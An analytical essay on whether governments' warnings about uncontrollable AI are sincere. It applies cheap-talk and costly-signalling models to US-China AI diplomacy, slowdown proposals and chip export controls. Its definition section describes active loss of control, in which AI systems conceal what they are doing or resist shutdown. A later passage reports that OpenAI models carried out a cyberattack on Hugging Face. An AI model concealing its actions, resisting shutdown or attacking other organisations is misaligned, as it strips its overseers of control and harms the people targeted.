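# Strategic reasons a government might feign or inflate concern about uncontrollable AI

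## What counts as feigned or inflated concern about AI?

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower development of the most advanced systems, citing safety. China's foreign ministry replied by condemning "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "Cold War playbook" against China. President Trump called AI takeover a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

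The people suspected in that exchange ran companies, but governments attract similar suspicion. Some warn that advanced AI could escape human control, and their rivals often see the warning as a tactic. Whether the rivals are right depends on what a government privately believes, which outsiders rarely see, and on what its officials mean by their words.

### Loss of control

The feared event is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems are those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. In the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the second condition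 was "no clear path to regaining control". Thirty governments, including those of China and the United States, nominated experts to the panel that advised on the first edition, so the idea is not confined to one side.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight, such as by concealing what they are doing or resisting being shut down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that such behaviour could be designed deliberately or arise by accident. In passive loss of control, people hand AI systems important decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition makes this worse, since a company or an army that insists on checking everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

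Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time; others consider even human extinction plausible. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell short of the level required. That judgement is now slightly out of date, because in July OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei gave the attack as one reason for slowing down.

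Honest experts disagree so widely about uncontrollable AI that a government could sincerely hold almost any view, and the science alone can't show that it is pretending.

An official who uses a broad definition of loss of control can also sound far more alarmed than one who uses a narrow definition, without exaggerating. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that its developer cannot reliably direct might meet that definition but fall far short of the Safety Report's.

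### Four relations between belief and statement

Suppose a government privately puts the chance of losing control of AI over some period at *p*, and talks in public as though the chance were *s*. (No government is this tidy, but the letters keep the cases apart.)

Feigned concern is alarm that a government professes without believing it, meaning that *s* is high and *p* is roughly zero. Chinese leaders offer a possible example, since they have said for years that AI must remain under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that worries about superintelligent AI, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and the title suggests that it finds them encouraging. Others see a bid for influence. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, published by China's Ministry of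 Foreign Affairs, includes a question from a state broadcaster's reporter about claims that Beijing was using its AI conference in Shanghai to seek support from the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even if those claims are right, the concern would be feigned only if Chinese leaders also thought runaway AI was not a real risk, which the claims don't address.

Inflated concern is alarm that a government states more strongly than its real estimate warrants, so *p* is above zero but *s* is higher. A statement by China's defence ministry in March 2026 may be an example. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a reporter asked about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI and its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesperson, Jiang Bin, objected to violations of sovereignty and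 the pursuit of military dominance, and added that such uses of AI "risk technological runaway". The concern was inflated if the ministry's analysts think runaway is a remote possibility and Jiang mentioned it to strengthen a complaint about American power. But the ministry may have meant what it said, because letting algorithms make an army's decisions is a well-known route to passive loss of control.

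With convenient concern, the government says what it believes (*s* equals *p*), and saying it also serves another of its interests. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI, issued at a British summit. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had long worried about being shut out of international rule-making. Signing kept them involved in that process. Sheehan left open whether the signature reflected real concern or manoeuvring. It was convenient concern if Chinese leaders believed the declaration, and feigned concern if they thought the danger imaginary.

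Officials may come to believe in a danger partly because the belief suits them. This still counts as convenient concern here because the belief is sincere, even if it is also biased.

Feigned calm is the reverse of the first two cases. A government worries but denies it, so *s* is below *p*. It might do this because alarm can frighten investors, for example. ABC News noted that American shares slipped at the prospect of a slower AI build-out. Trump's "hoax" posts are a possible instance. His administration had already issued a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that later in September the White House announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents involving it. These steps would be odd if the administration thought the danger was a hoax, but they don't prove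 that it was secretly worried. Anthropic's wider quarrel with the administration could account for the ban, and a communication channel is an easy precaution even for people who expect never to need it. Trump has also consistently resisted oversight of AI, so the simplest reading, that he believes what he posted, remains a good one.

### Why a motive does not prove a lie

Benefiting from a warning about AI doesn't prove that a government is insincere, though accusations of feigned concern usually assume it does. A small calculation shows the flaw in this inference.

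Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be privately alarmed or unalarmed. An alarmed government would issue a public warning nine times out of ten, and an unalarmed government with nothing to gain would do so one time out of ten. On hearing a warning, the observer should be 90% confident that the alarm is real. If the unalarmed government had enough to gain that it would also warn nine times out of ten, a warning would no longer distinguish the two, and the observer should be only 50% confident.

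So the motive does matter: it has taken away the reason to believe the warning. But 50% is where the observer started. To push the figure lower, someone would have to show that an alarmed government is *less* likely to warn than an unalarmed one. That could be so, if frightened governments tend to feign calm, but it needs an argument of its own. (Statements that cost nothing to make and bind nobody, which economists call cheap talk, are especially exposed to this loss of value.)

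A motive can also be defined so broadly that it fits every position. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. The experts may be right, but if warning about AI and dismissing the warnings both count as containment, nobody can use that motive to tell which Americans are sincere.

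Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is true. Amodei's essay asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would help American companies keep their lead, but the attack on Hugging Face that it cited did happen. Playing down the risks can also be self-interested. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has described the risks as overblown, and he too could be right. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that official Chinese criticism of Amodei was overwhelmingly about how he talks about China and said little about whether AI development should slow. Readers would learn much more from those editorials about his alleged motives than about the danger.

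### Whose concern, and about what

"Government" here means the people who set the official position. In the United States, that includes the president and the officials who speak for the administration, and in China, the leaders of the Communist Party and the ministries that carry out their policy. It doesn't include company executives or university scientists, even when ministers listen to them.

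The restriction matters because the two groups often differ. While China's foreign ministry was dismissing the slowdown proposal, some influential members of its AI policy community described to Sheehan and Zhuang a growing worry about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response. This may only mean that people in China disagree. It would suggest feigned calm if there were evidence that the people who wrote the ministry's reply shared the worry.

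It can be hard to tell whether a statement represents a government's position. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Such an article is evidence about the official line, but weaker evidence than a decision by the leadership would be.

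Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and a translator into English has to choose one. For years, Sheehan writes, senior Party leaders used a phrase about ensuring that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The context suggested that they meant national security and Chinese sovereign control over the technology, though the phrase sounds like worry about runaway machines. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes also required *anquan* evaluations, which were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. A foreign reader who mistook the phrase or the evaluations for signs of fear of losing control of AI, and then saw no action against that danger, might accuse Beijing of feigning a concern it had never expressed.

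Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a concern about public safety as more censorship. In July 2024 a major Party policy document called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while generated content came up in a different section. Sheehan concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It remained unclear which threats these were. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, and a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, pointed more directly to the risks of large models. When the official English text uses "safety", the surrounding text is usually a better guide to the meaning than the word itself.

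### The American lead, and four motives for alarm

The United States leads in AI capability, and China is the closest laggard, some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between the two countries, but the leading closed models are American and the best open one is Chinese. For publicly available models, three to five months is a reasonable rough estimate. Unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller.

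The United States also restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and has persuaded some allies to do the same. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these export controls and a crackdown on training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Four motives for feigning or inflating concern follow from these positions and from ordinary politics:

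- A laggard may call for restraint in the hope that the leader slows down and the gap closes.
- A leader may warn of danger to justify export controls and other measures that keep the laggard behind.
- Any government may use alarm to gain standing abroad, by presenting itself as the responsible power and claiming a part in writing the rules.
- Any government may use it at home, where a frightening technology can help to win votes, budgets or new powers.

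## When can a government's alarm be believed?

A government with any of these motives would have reason to sound alarmed even if it wasn't. Scholars of war have long studied a version of this problem, in which a state that would rather back down than fight still has reason to threaten war.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example from July 1914. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, and Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Serbia being crushed. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia would want to sound resolute whether or not it intended to fight. Three days before the warning, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

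Fearon's model has two states. State A can seize something from state B, which then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B, but before A acts, B can make an announcement without penalty. If A seized less after a tough announcement than after a mild one, B would make the tough one whether it was resolute or timid, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that the announcement changes neither how much A seizes nor the risk of war, unless A chooses at random between amounts to seize. States can also have reasons to understate their resolve, for instance to avoid looking like the aggressor.

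Alarm about AI fits this model if a government wants its rival to slow down as much as possible, no matter how dangerous AI really is. Such a government would always choose the most frightening words, and the rival would be right to ignore them. But a government that thought the danger slight might not want a drastic slowdown, perhaps because it would have to slow down too, or because its own economy relied on the rival's technology. The rival could then learn something from its words.

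### What a biased government can still convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how far cheap talk can be believed. In their model, a sender knows something a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then acts.

For a warning about AI, let *t* be the danger, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The sender knows *t*. The receiver wants to slow its AI development by *t*, and the sender wants it to slow by *t* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias, the extra slowing it wants for its own advantage. Both sides know *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual slowdown and the one it wants.

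Complete honesty can't last under these conditions. If the receiver believed every report, a sender with a bias of 0.1 who saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1, the sender would then add 0.2, and the receiver would soon learn very little from the reports.

Vaguer messages do better. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", and says "low" when *t* is below some cutoff *c*. On hearing "low", the receiver knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, so it slows by the midpoint, *c*/2. On hearing "high", it slows by (1 + *c*)/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff has to find these two responses equally good, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch messages. Its ideal slowdown, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

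*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the receiver slows by 0.15 if the sender says "low" and by 0.65 if it says "high". A sender who sees a danger of 0.25 wants a slowdown of 0.35. It would exaggerate a little if it could, but the only exaggeration available is "high". Because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is, the sender truthfully says "low".

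The cutoff falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at *b* = ¼. At or above that level, the sender would say "high" whatever it saw, and the receiver would slow by 0.5, as it would without any message. When the bias is below 1/12, a third message is possible. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule that each range of danger is 4*b* wider than the one below it. Mild warnings are therefore more precise than severe ones.

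The table gives the most informative set of messages at several levels of bias. The last column gives the fraction by which the messages reduce the receiver's average squared error in estimating the danger.

| Bias *b* | Ranges of danger that the messages distinguish | How far the receiver slows | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0–0.30, 0.30–1 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 63% |
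| 0.20 | 0–0.10, 0.10–1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.50 | 0% |

So the sender's message tells the receiver less as the bias grows, and a large enough bias makes it uninformative. Because the receiver allows for the bias, it doesn't increase the average slowdown, which is 0.5 in every row. Both sides would do better on average if the sender had no bias.

The direction of the bias matters too. A government that wants its rival to slow down is at its most informative when it calls the danger low. For a government that wants everyone to keep building, the ranges flip, and its warnings are the precise messages. If the Trump administration's bias runs towards calm, its "hoax" posts reveal little about what it believes, and an official American warning would reveal a lot. (If it also wanted a reason for tighter export controls, the biases would pull in opposite directions and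 an outsider would struggle to say which was larger.)

The model also has an outcome that game theorists call babbling, which is possible at every level of bias. The receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to choose them carefully, and the receiver is therefore right to ignore them. Two governments could remain in this situation even if their interests were quite close, if each had decided that the other's talk about AI was a tactic.

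Longer conversations can improve on a single message. Wolitzky describes a scheme by Krishna and Morgan for a bias of 0.1. The sender first says whether the danger is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery that neither side controls gives a 5/9 chance that the talks continue, in which case the sender also says whether the danger is above 0.4. Senders just below 0.2 stay honest because, if they claimed to be above it, the talks might end before they could explain that the danger is only moderate. The improvement is tiny at this level of bias (64% of the error removed, against 63%), but related schemes can convey something at biases up to about 0.35, including some at which a single message conveys nothing. This is a modest argument for governments to keep talking about AI even when they distrust each other.

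A government's alarm is easier to believe when the receiver can check the evidence for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose every government could prove that the danger was at least as high as it believed. The most worried government would show its evidence to distinguish itself from the rest. The next most worried would then do the same, and so on, until only governments with nothing to show stayed silent. In practice, a frightened government might still keep quiet, because evidence of what an AI system can do often reveals how the system works or who has it.

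### Acts that cost something

A government without such evidence can send a costly signal instead. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat or promise costly. A leader who ties hands creates a penalty for failing to follow through, usually anger among voters or other domestic audiences. A leader who sinks costs spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this also makes war more likely. Fearon conceded that real leaders don't always behave this way, and left open why.

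Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two mechanisms differ in two respects at once, namely when the state pays and whether the payment depends on what it does next. Combining the two respects gives four mechanisms. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI:

- A state ties its hands with a public commitment that would hurt to break. The AI examples are unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and promises to test models.
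- It sinks costs by paying up front, whatever happens later, as with licensing and registration requirements for algorithms or large investments in testing facilities.
- It takes on installment costs when it commits itself to payments in the future, such as those for continuing verification of AI systems or for tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
- It pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of them later, depending on what it does. Examples are investments in AI models that people can more easily interpret, and alternative ways of designing AI systems.

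Most real signals combine these mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which is expensive both to build and to run. A government that slowed its own AI laboratories would lose some income immediately and more each month, and it would face embarrassment if it quietly let them speed up again.

An act shows that a government is worried about losing control of AI only if an unworried government would not do the same. Some of CSET's examples would be poor tests by this standard. A testing facility helps to build better AI as well as safer AI, so an unworried government might pay for one anyway. Registration of algorithms can serve censorship. A vote or a policy statement binds a government only if someone is willing to punish a breach, which makes it hard to distinguish from empty talk.

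In an example with invented numbers, a state loses 5 by slowing its own laboratories and gains *G* if its rival believes the alarm. A sincere state also gains 6 in safety from slowing, because it thinks the danger is real, while a feigner gains nothing in safety. A state that doesn't slow down gets zero. If the rival believes the alarm, slowing therefore leaves the sincere state with *G* + 1 and the feigner with *G* − 5.

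If *G* is 3, a feigner would lose 2 by copying the slowdown, so only sincere states slow down and the rival can safely believe them. If *G* is 8, copying looks worthwhile, and the slowdown becomes a less reliable sign of sincerity.

The signal fails gradually, since a rival that expects some feigners to slow down will find a slowdown less convincing. Suppose the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be sincere or feigning, and that partial belief is worth a proportional share of *G*. At *G* = 8, feigners would copy the slowdown 60% of the time, leaving the rival 62.5% confident that a state that slows down is sincere. That confidence is worth 5 to a feigner, the same amount it loses by slowing down. Once *G* reaches 10, every feigner copies the slowdown and the rival learns nothing from it.

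A signal that requires a larger sacrifice could restore the difference. At *G* = 8, a slowdown that sacrifices 9 would deter the feigner, who would lose 1 overall, but not the sincere state, which would still gain 5. In general, the sacrifice must be more than *G* and less than *G* + 6. This range exists only because a sincere government places an extra value of 6 on safety. If the two kinds of government valued safety equally, no sacrifice would separate them.

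A sincere government may also decline to slow down, if it would lose more than *G* + 6 by doing so. A laggard that feared AI, but feared falling further behind even more, could be in this position. Its failure to act would wrongly look like proof that it was feigning concern.

### When the prize is very large

A government may gain enormously from convincing a rival if governments think that advanced AI will decide which of them dominates the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied a related problem: whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They found that sunk costs are a poor way to do this, because an aggressive state would always be willing to bear them too. It gains even more than a peaceful state from calming its rivals, since it keeps the chance to dominate them later.

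The same problem could arise with alarm. In the example above, *G* was the same for both kinds of state. Suppose instead that *G*, the value of the rival's belief, is 8 for a sincere state and 15 for a feigner, which plans to race ahead while the rival slows. The cost would have to be above 15 to deter the feigner and below 14 for the sincere state to accept it, which is impossible.

Tied hands can fail as a signal because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefits. Other countries can punish a state only while it still needs them, and a state with overwhelming AI might not need them. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment, although the assets would have to be worth more to it than what it would gain from the breach.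 Few governments have done anything like this.

They also point out that most signalling models assume a state's intentions stay fixed. Sacrifices that one government makes to show its concern may be weak evidence of what the next one intends. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. A rival that took the order as a sign of sincere alarm would still have been wrong to treat it as a lasting American position.

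### Reputation and second audiences

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one that lies today may find it harder to persuade others later. Anne Sartori developed this argument in the early 2000s, and Trager (2024) summarises it in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* as the claim that the need to maintain a bargaining reputation lends credibility to threats. A false statement can therefore harm a government even if making it required no sacrifice. Fearon (1995) also allows for this, if the later dealings are frequent enough and similar enough to the first.

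How well reputation keeps governments honest about AI depends on the chance of exposure. If a government gains 5 units of benefit from a false alarm, and a reputation for honesty is worth 20 over the coming years, lying is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. A bluff about going to war is often exposed within weeks, when the other side refuses to back down. But a government that says there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI within ten years would be hard to expose, because an honest forecaster would also expect those years to pass without a loss of control. Leaked documents might show that officials never believed the figure. Without such leaks, reputation should do more to keep governments honest about things that others can check, such as whether they have slowed their AI laboratories, than about forecasts.

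A second listener can also keep a speaker honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied cheap talk with two audiences in 1989. According to Wolitzky's summary, a sender who would like to exaggerate to one audience and understate to the other may tell the truth when both are listening.

A government might want a foreign rival to slow by 0.2 more than the danger warrants, and its own companies to slow by 0.2 less. In private, it would exaggerate the danger to the rival and understate it to the companies. If it has to give both the same message, and cares equally about how each responds, the two biases cancel and its best policy is to report the danger accurately. This is one reason to give some weight to the *Qiushi* article of November 2026. A warning in the Party's theoretical journal reaches the officials who run China's own AI policy, and Beijing would gain little from frightening them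 if it only wanted an American slowdown. But it might have other domestic reasons to publish the warning, in which case the domestic audience would be another source of bias.

Publicity can also prevent an honest exchange. A government whose interests match an ally's but clash with a rival's can be frank with the ally in private, but if the rival is listening, it may have nothing credible to say to either. Trager also cites work by Shuhei Kurizaki on how states sometimes make threats privately to avoid stirring up public feeling in the country they are threatening. A government that says little in public about losing control of AI may therefore be saying more in private.

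### What the models assume about belief

In all of these models the sender is certain of its private information. Crawford and Sobel's sender sees *t* exactly, and the sincere state in the slowdown example knows that safety is worth 6 to it. No government knows the danger of advanced AI this well, and many probably have no settled estimate. A government that has talked itself into a convenient belief will also pass any test that judges sincerity by what a government will give up, since it will give up as much as one whose belief rests on good evidence.

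The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the sender's bias, but real governments have to guess it. If China's true bias were 0.1 and American officials believed it was 0.3, they would ignore warnings that could have removed more than half of their error.

Treating a state as a single speaker causes further problems with AI because companies do most of the work in the field. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Such researchers might interpret an American company's decision to slow down as a signal from the US government.

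Some models of the AI race leave out such differences of belief. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The value of winning safely is 1, and the cost of losing control is *C*. The paper treats *C* as an objective fact and leaves each state's belief about it to future work, though it notes that a RAND Corporation model, also from 2026, includes beliefs about costs.

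Their formulas can still show how a state might gain by hiding its real belief about *C*. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology. Whatever its rival does, a state races if it puts *C* below about 1.6 and pauses if it puts *C* above about 8.9. In between, it pauses only if it expects its rival to pause. Suppose one state privately puts *C* at 1 but talks as though it were 5, while its rival sincerely puts it at 5. If the rival believes the talk and pauses, the feigning state can race, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. By its own estimate of *C*, its expected payoff roughly doubles, from 0.28 to 0.57.

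Words alone can't expose a government that feigns alarm to get its rival to pause. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) gives two conditions for cheap talk to be informative: the two sides must share some interest, and senders who know different things must want different responses. An AI race meets the first condition, because losing control would hurt both states. But if the rival can only race or pause, it fails the second, because every government would like its rival to pause, however worried it is. There is more room for honest talk when a slowdown comes in degrees and binds both sides, because a government that saw little danger would then have to give up some of its own progress in any large slowdown it asked for.

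## What does a government that is behind gain by urging restraint?

Whether a government that is behind could catch up by urging restraint depends on the terms of the agreement. Some terms would close the gap, while others would preserve or widen it.

### Four agreements, measured in months

The terms are easiest to compare if we measure AI capability in months of normal progress. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and each side normally makes one month of progress per calendar month. Without an agreement, the laggard reaches the leader's present level in three months, but by then the leader has advanced too and the gap is still three months.

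Now suppose both sides agree not to build anything more capable than the leader's current best system. The leader has to stop at once, while the laggard carries on and catches up in three months.

By contrast, a complete halt stops both sides where they are, so the trailing government stays three months behind for as long as the halt lasts.

If both go at half speed, the gap in capability is also unchanged, but the laggard needs six months to cover it. (Anyone who measured the gap by how long the laggard took to match the leader's scores would eventually report that it had doubled, although neither side had gained on the other.)

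Finally, suppose the leader goes at half speed and also denies the laggard chips, which cuts the laggard to a quarter of its normal speed. In a year the leader advances by six months and the laggard by three, so the gap grows from three months to six. The table also includes a case in which the laggard secretly ignores a half-speed agreement.

| Terms | Leader's progress in a year | Laggard's progress in a year | Gap after a year |
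|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | 0 | 3 | none |
| Full stop by both | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Half speed for both | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Half speed for the leader, quarter speed for the laggard | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Half speed for the leader, normal speed for a cheating laggard | 6 | 12 | laggard leads by 3 |

A cynical laggard would therefore propose a ceiling, and the lower the better. With a ceiling six months above the leader's present level, the laggard would wait nine months to draw level instead of three. It would also be glad of a slowdown that bound only the leader, or one that bound both sides but that it could easily evade. It would refuse any slowdown that came with chip denial. (The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 came with tighter chip controls, so a Chinese refusal of it says little about whether Beijing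 fears AI.)

Whether a government that is behind would want a full stop to AI development depends on how it expects the gap to change without one. If it expected to overtake the leader, it would refuse. But suppose it was three months behind and export controls already held it to three-quarters of the leader's speed. Without an agreement, it would be six months behind after a year, so it would gain from a full stop that kept the gap at three.

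McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes a similar point from the leader's side. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. A Chinese government that saw the gap growing that fast and considered American AI a serious threat would probably welcome talks that put even modest limits on the United States. If that is right, tighter controls would also give Beijing a stronger reason to sound alarmed, making its alarm harder for Washington to interpret.

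The table assumes that the laggard's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. That is doubtful if the laggard relies on distillation, training its models on the outputs of stronger ones. Distillation would help it reach a ceiling at the leader's present level, because the systems it needs to copy already exist. It would help much less with getting ahead, so the cheating laggard in the table might catch up and then struggle to take the lead.

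Few real proposals are specific enough to place in the table, but some come close. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI development, which might last for decades. If it began today, China would stay in second place throughout. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that Chinese diplomats have suggested "pausing" AI development, which could mean either a ceiling or a full stop.

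Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that developers should not let models improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Such a limit would probably restrict the leading country first. Russia asked for a similar limit at the Hague conference of 1899, when it was struggling to afford new artillery. But self-improvement is also one of the most likely routes to loss of control, so an adviser who sincerely feared that outcome would recommend the same rule.

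### Chips as the price of talks

A government that is behind may care more about getting chips than about slowing the leader. If extra chips raised its speed by half, it would close a three-month gap in six months without the leader slowing down. China has a lot of room for such a gain. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) puts China's access to computing power at one-seventh of America's, and reports that China has often asked the United States to ease its chip controls as a condition for talking about AI.

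The clearest case is the first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), China sent foreign policy experts who aimed to get the export controls lifted. McGuire says that they complained about the controls, while people familiar with the talks told The Economist that they refused to discuss safety until the controls were lifted. The difference matters because a refusal would have made lifting the controls a condition for safety talks, which a complaint may not have done. These accounts are largely American recollections of a closed meeting, but in all of them the Chinese side wanted to talk about chips.

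Some outsiders thought China might be able to trade safety commitments for chips. An article in The Diplomat that month pointed out that the United States justified its controls partly by the danger of Chinese misuse of AI, so credible safety commitments from China would weaken the case for them. A government that is behind would then have good reason to profess concern, because it could get chips in exchange for promises. Singer notes that the Biden administration rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and argues that the Trump administration should do the same. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, agrees that governments shouldn't trade chips for promises about dangers that cross borders.

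Demanding concessions in exchange for talks doesn't show that a government's concern is insincere. A government can refuse to discuss a danger it believes in, especially if it thinks the other side wants the talks more. China also broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. American diplomats reasonably cite this as an example of Beijing manipulating dialogue for political gain, but few people would conclude from it that Chinese leaders think climate change is imaginary.

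By September 2026 Beijing may have stopped asking for chips in return for talks. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that it might no longer feel the need to, because Chinese laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April. Later events fit this account:

- In September the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during wider economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
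- Later that month Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the next exchange was due by November.
- On November 16 the United States tightened its controls. Data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.
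- China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the rules took effect, as Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reports.
- Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of an event on November 23, still described both countries as moving forward with the dialogue and the channel.

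China agreed to a dialogue without an obvious concession on chips, and new controls don't seem to have ended it. If chip relief had still been a firm condition, Beijing would probably have walked away. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from an unnamed adviser who doesn't speak for the leadership and an event announcement that isn't an official statement.

It is also unclear why the condition weakened. The adviser's explanation is that a government with better models has less need to beg for chips, but The Economist adds that Chinese leaders were finding the risk of AI going rogue harder to ignore. If the new controls hurt China's laboratories and Beijing again demanded chips before it would talk, the adviser's explanation would look right.

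### Information and delay

Talks about a shared danger can also help a laggard learn how the leader's systems work. Officials who compare safety tests have to reveal something about what their models can do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist that data for monitoring safety is hard to tell apart from information that matters for AI development. In the example above, if the laggard learned a method that saved it a month, the gap would shrink from three months to two, even if the talks achieved nothing else.

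American officials take this seriously enough to allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks between academics and retired officials. Singer supports official talks but thinks neither side should use them to explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or to share the specialist knowledge that makes a model more dangerous in fields such as biology.

The Geneva meeting is some evidence against the theory that China comes to talks mainly to gather information. A government with that aim would want to send people who could follow a technical briefing, and China sent diplomats. They might still have brought back useful information, but sending them fits an attempt to bargain over chips better than an attempt to learn how American models work.

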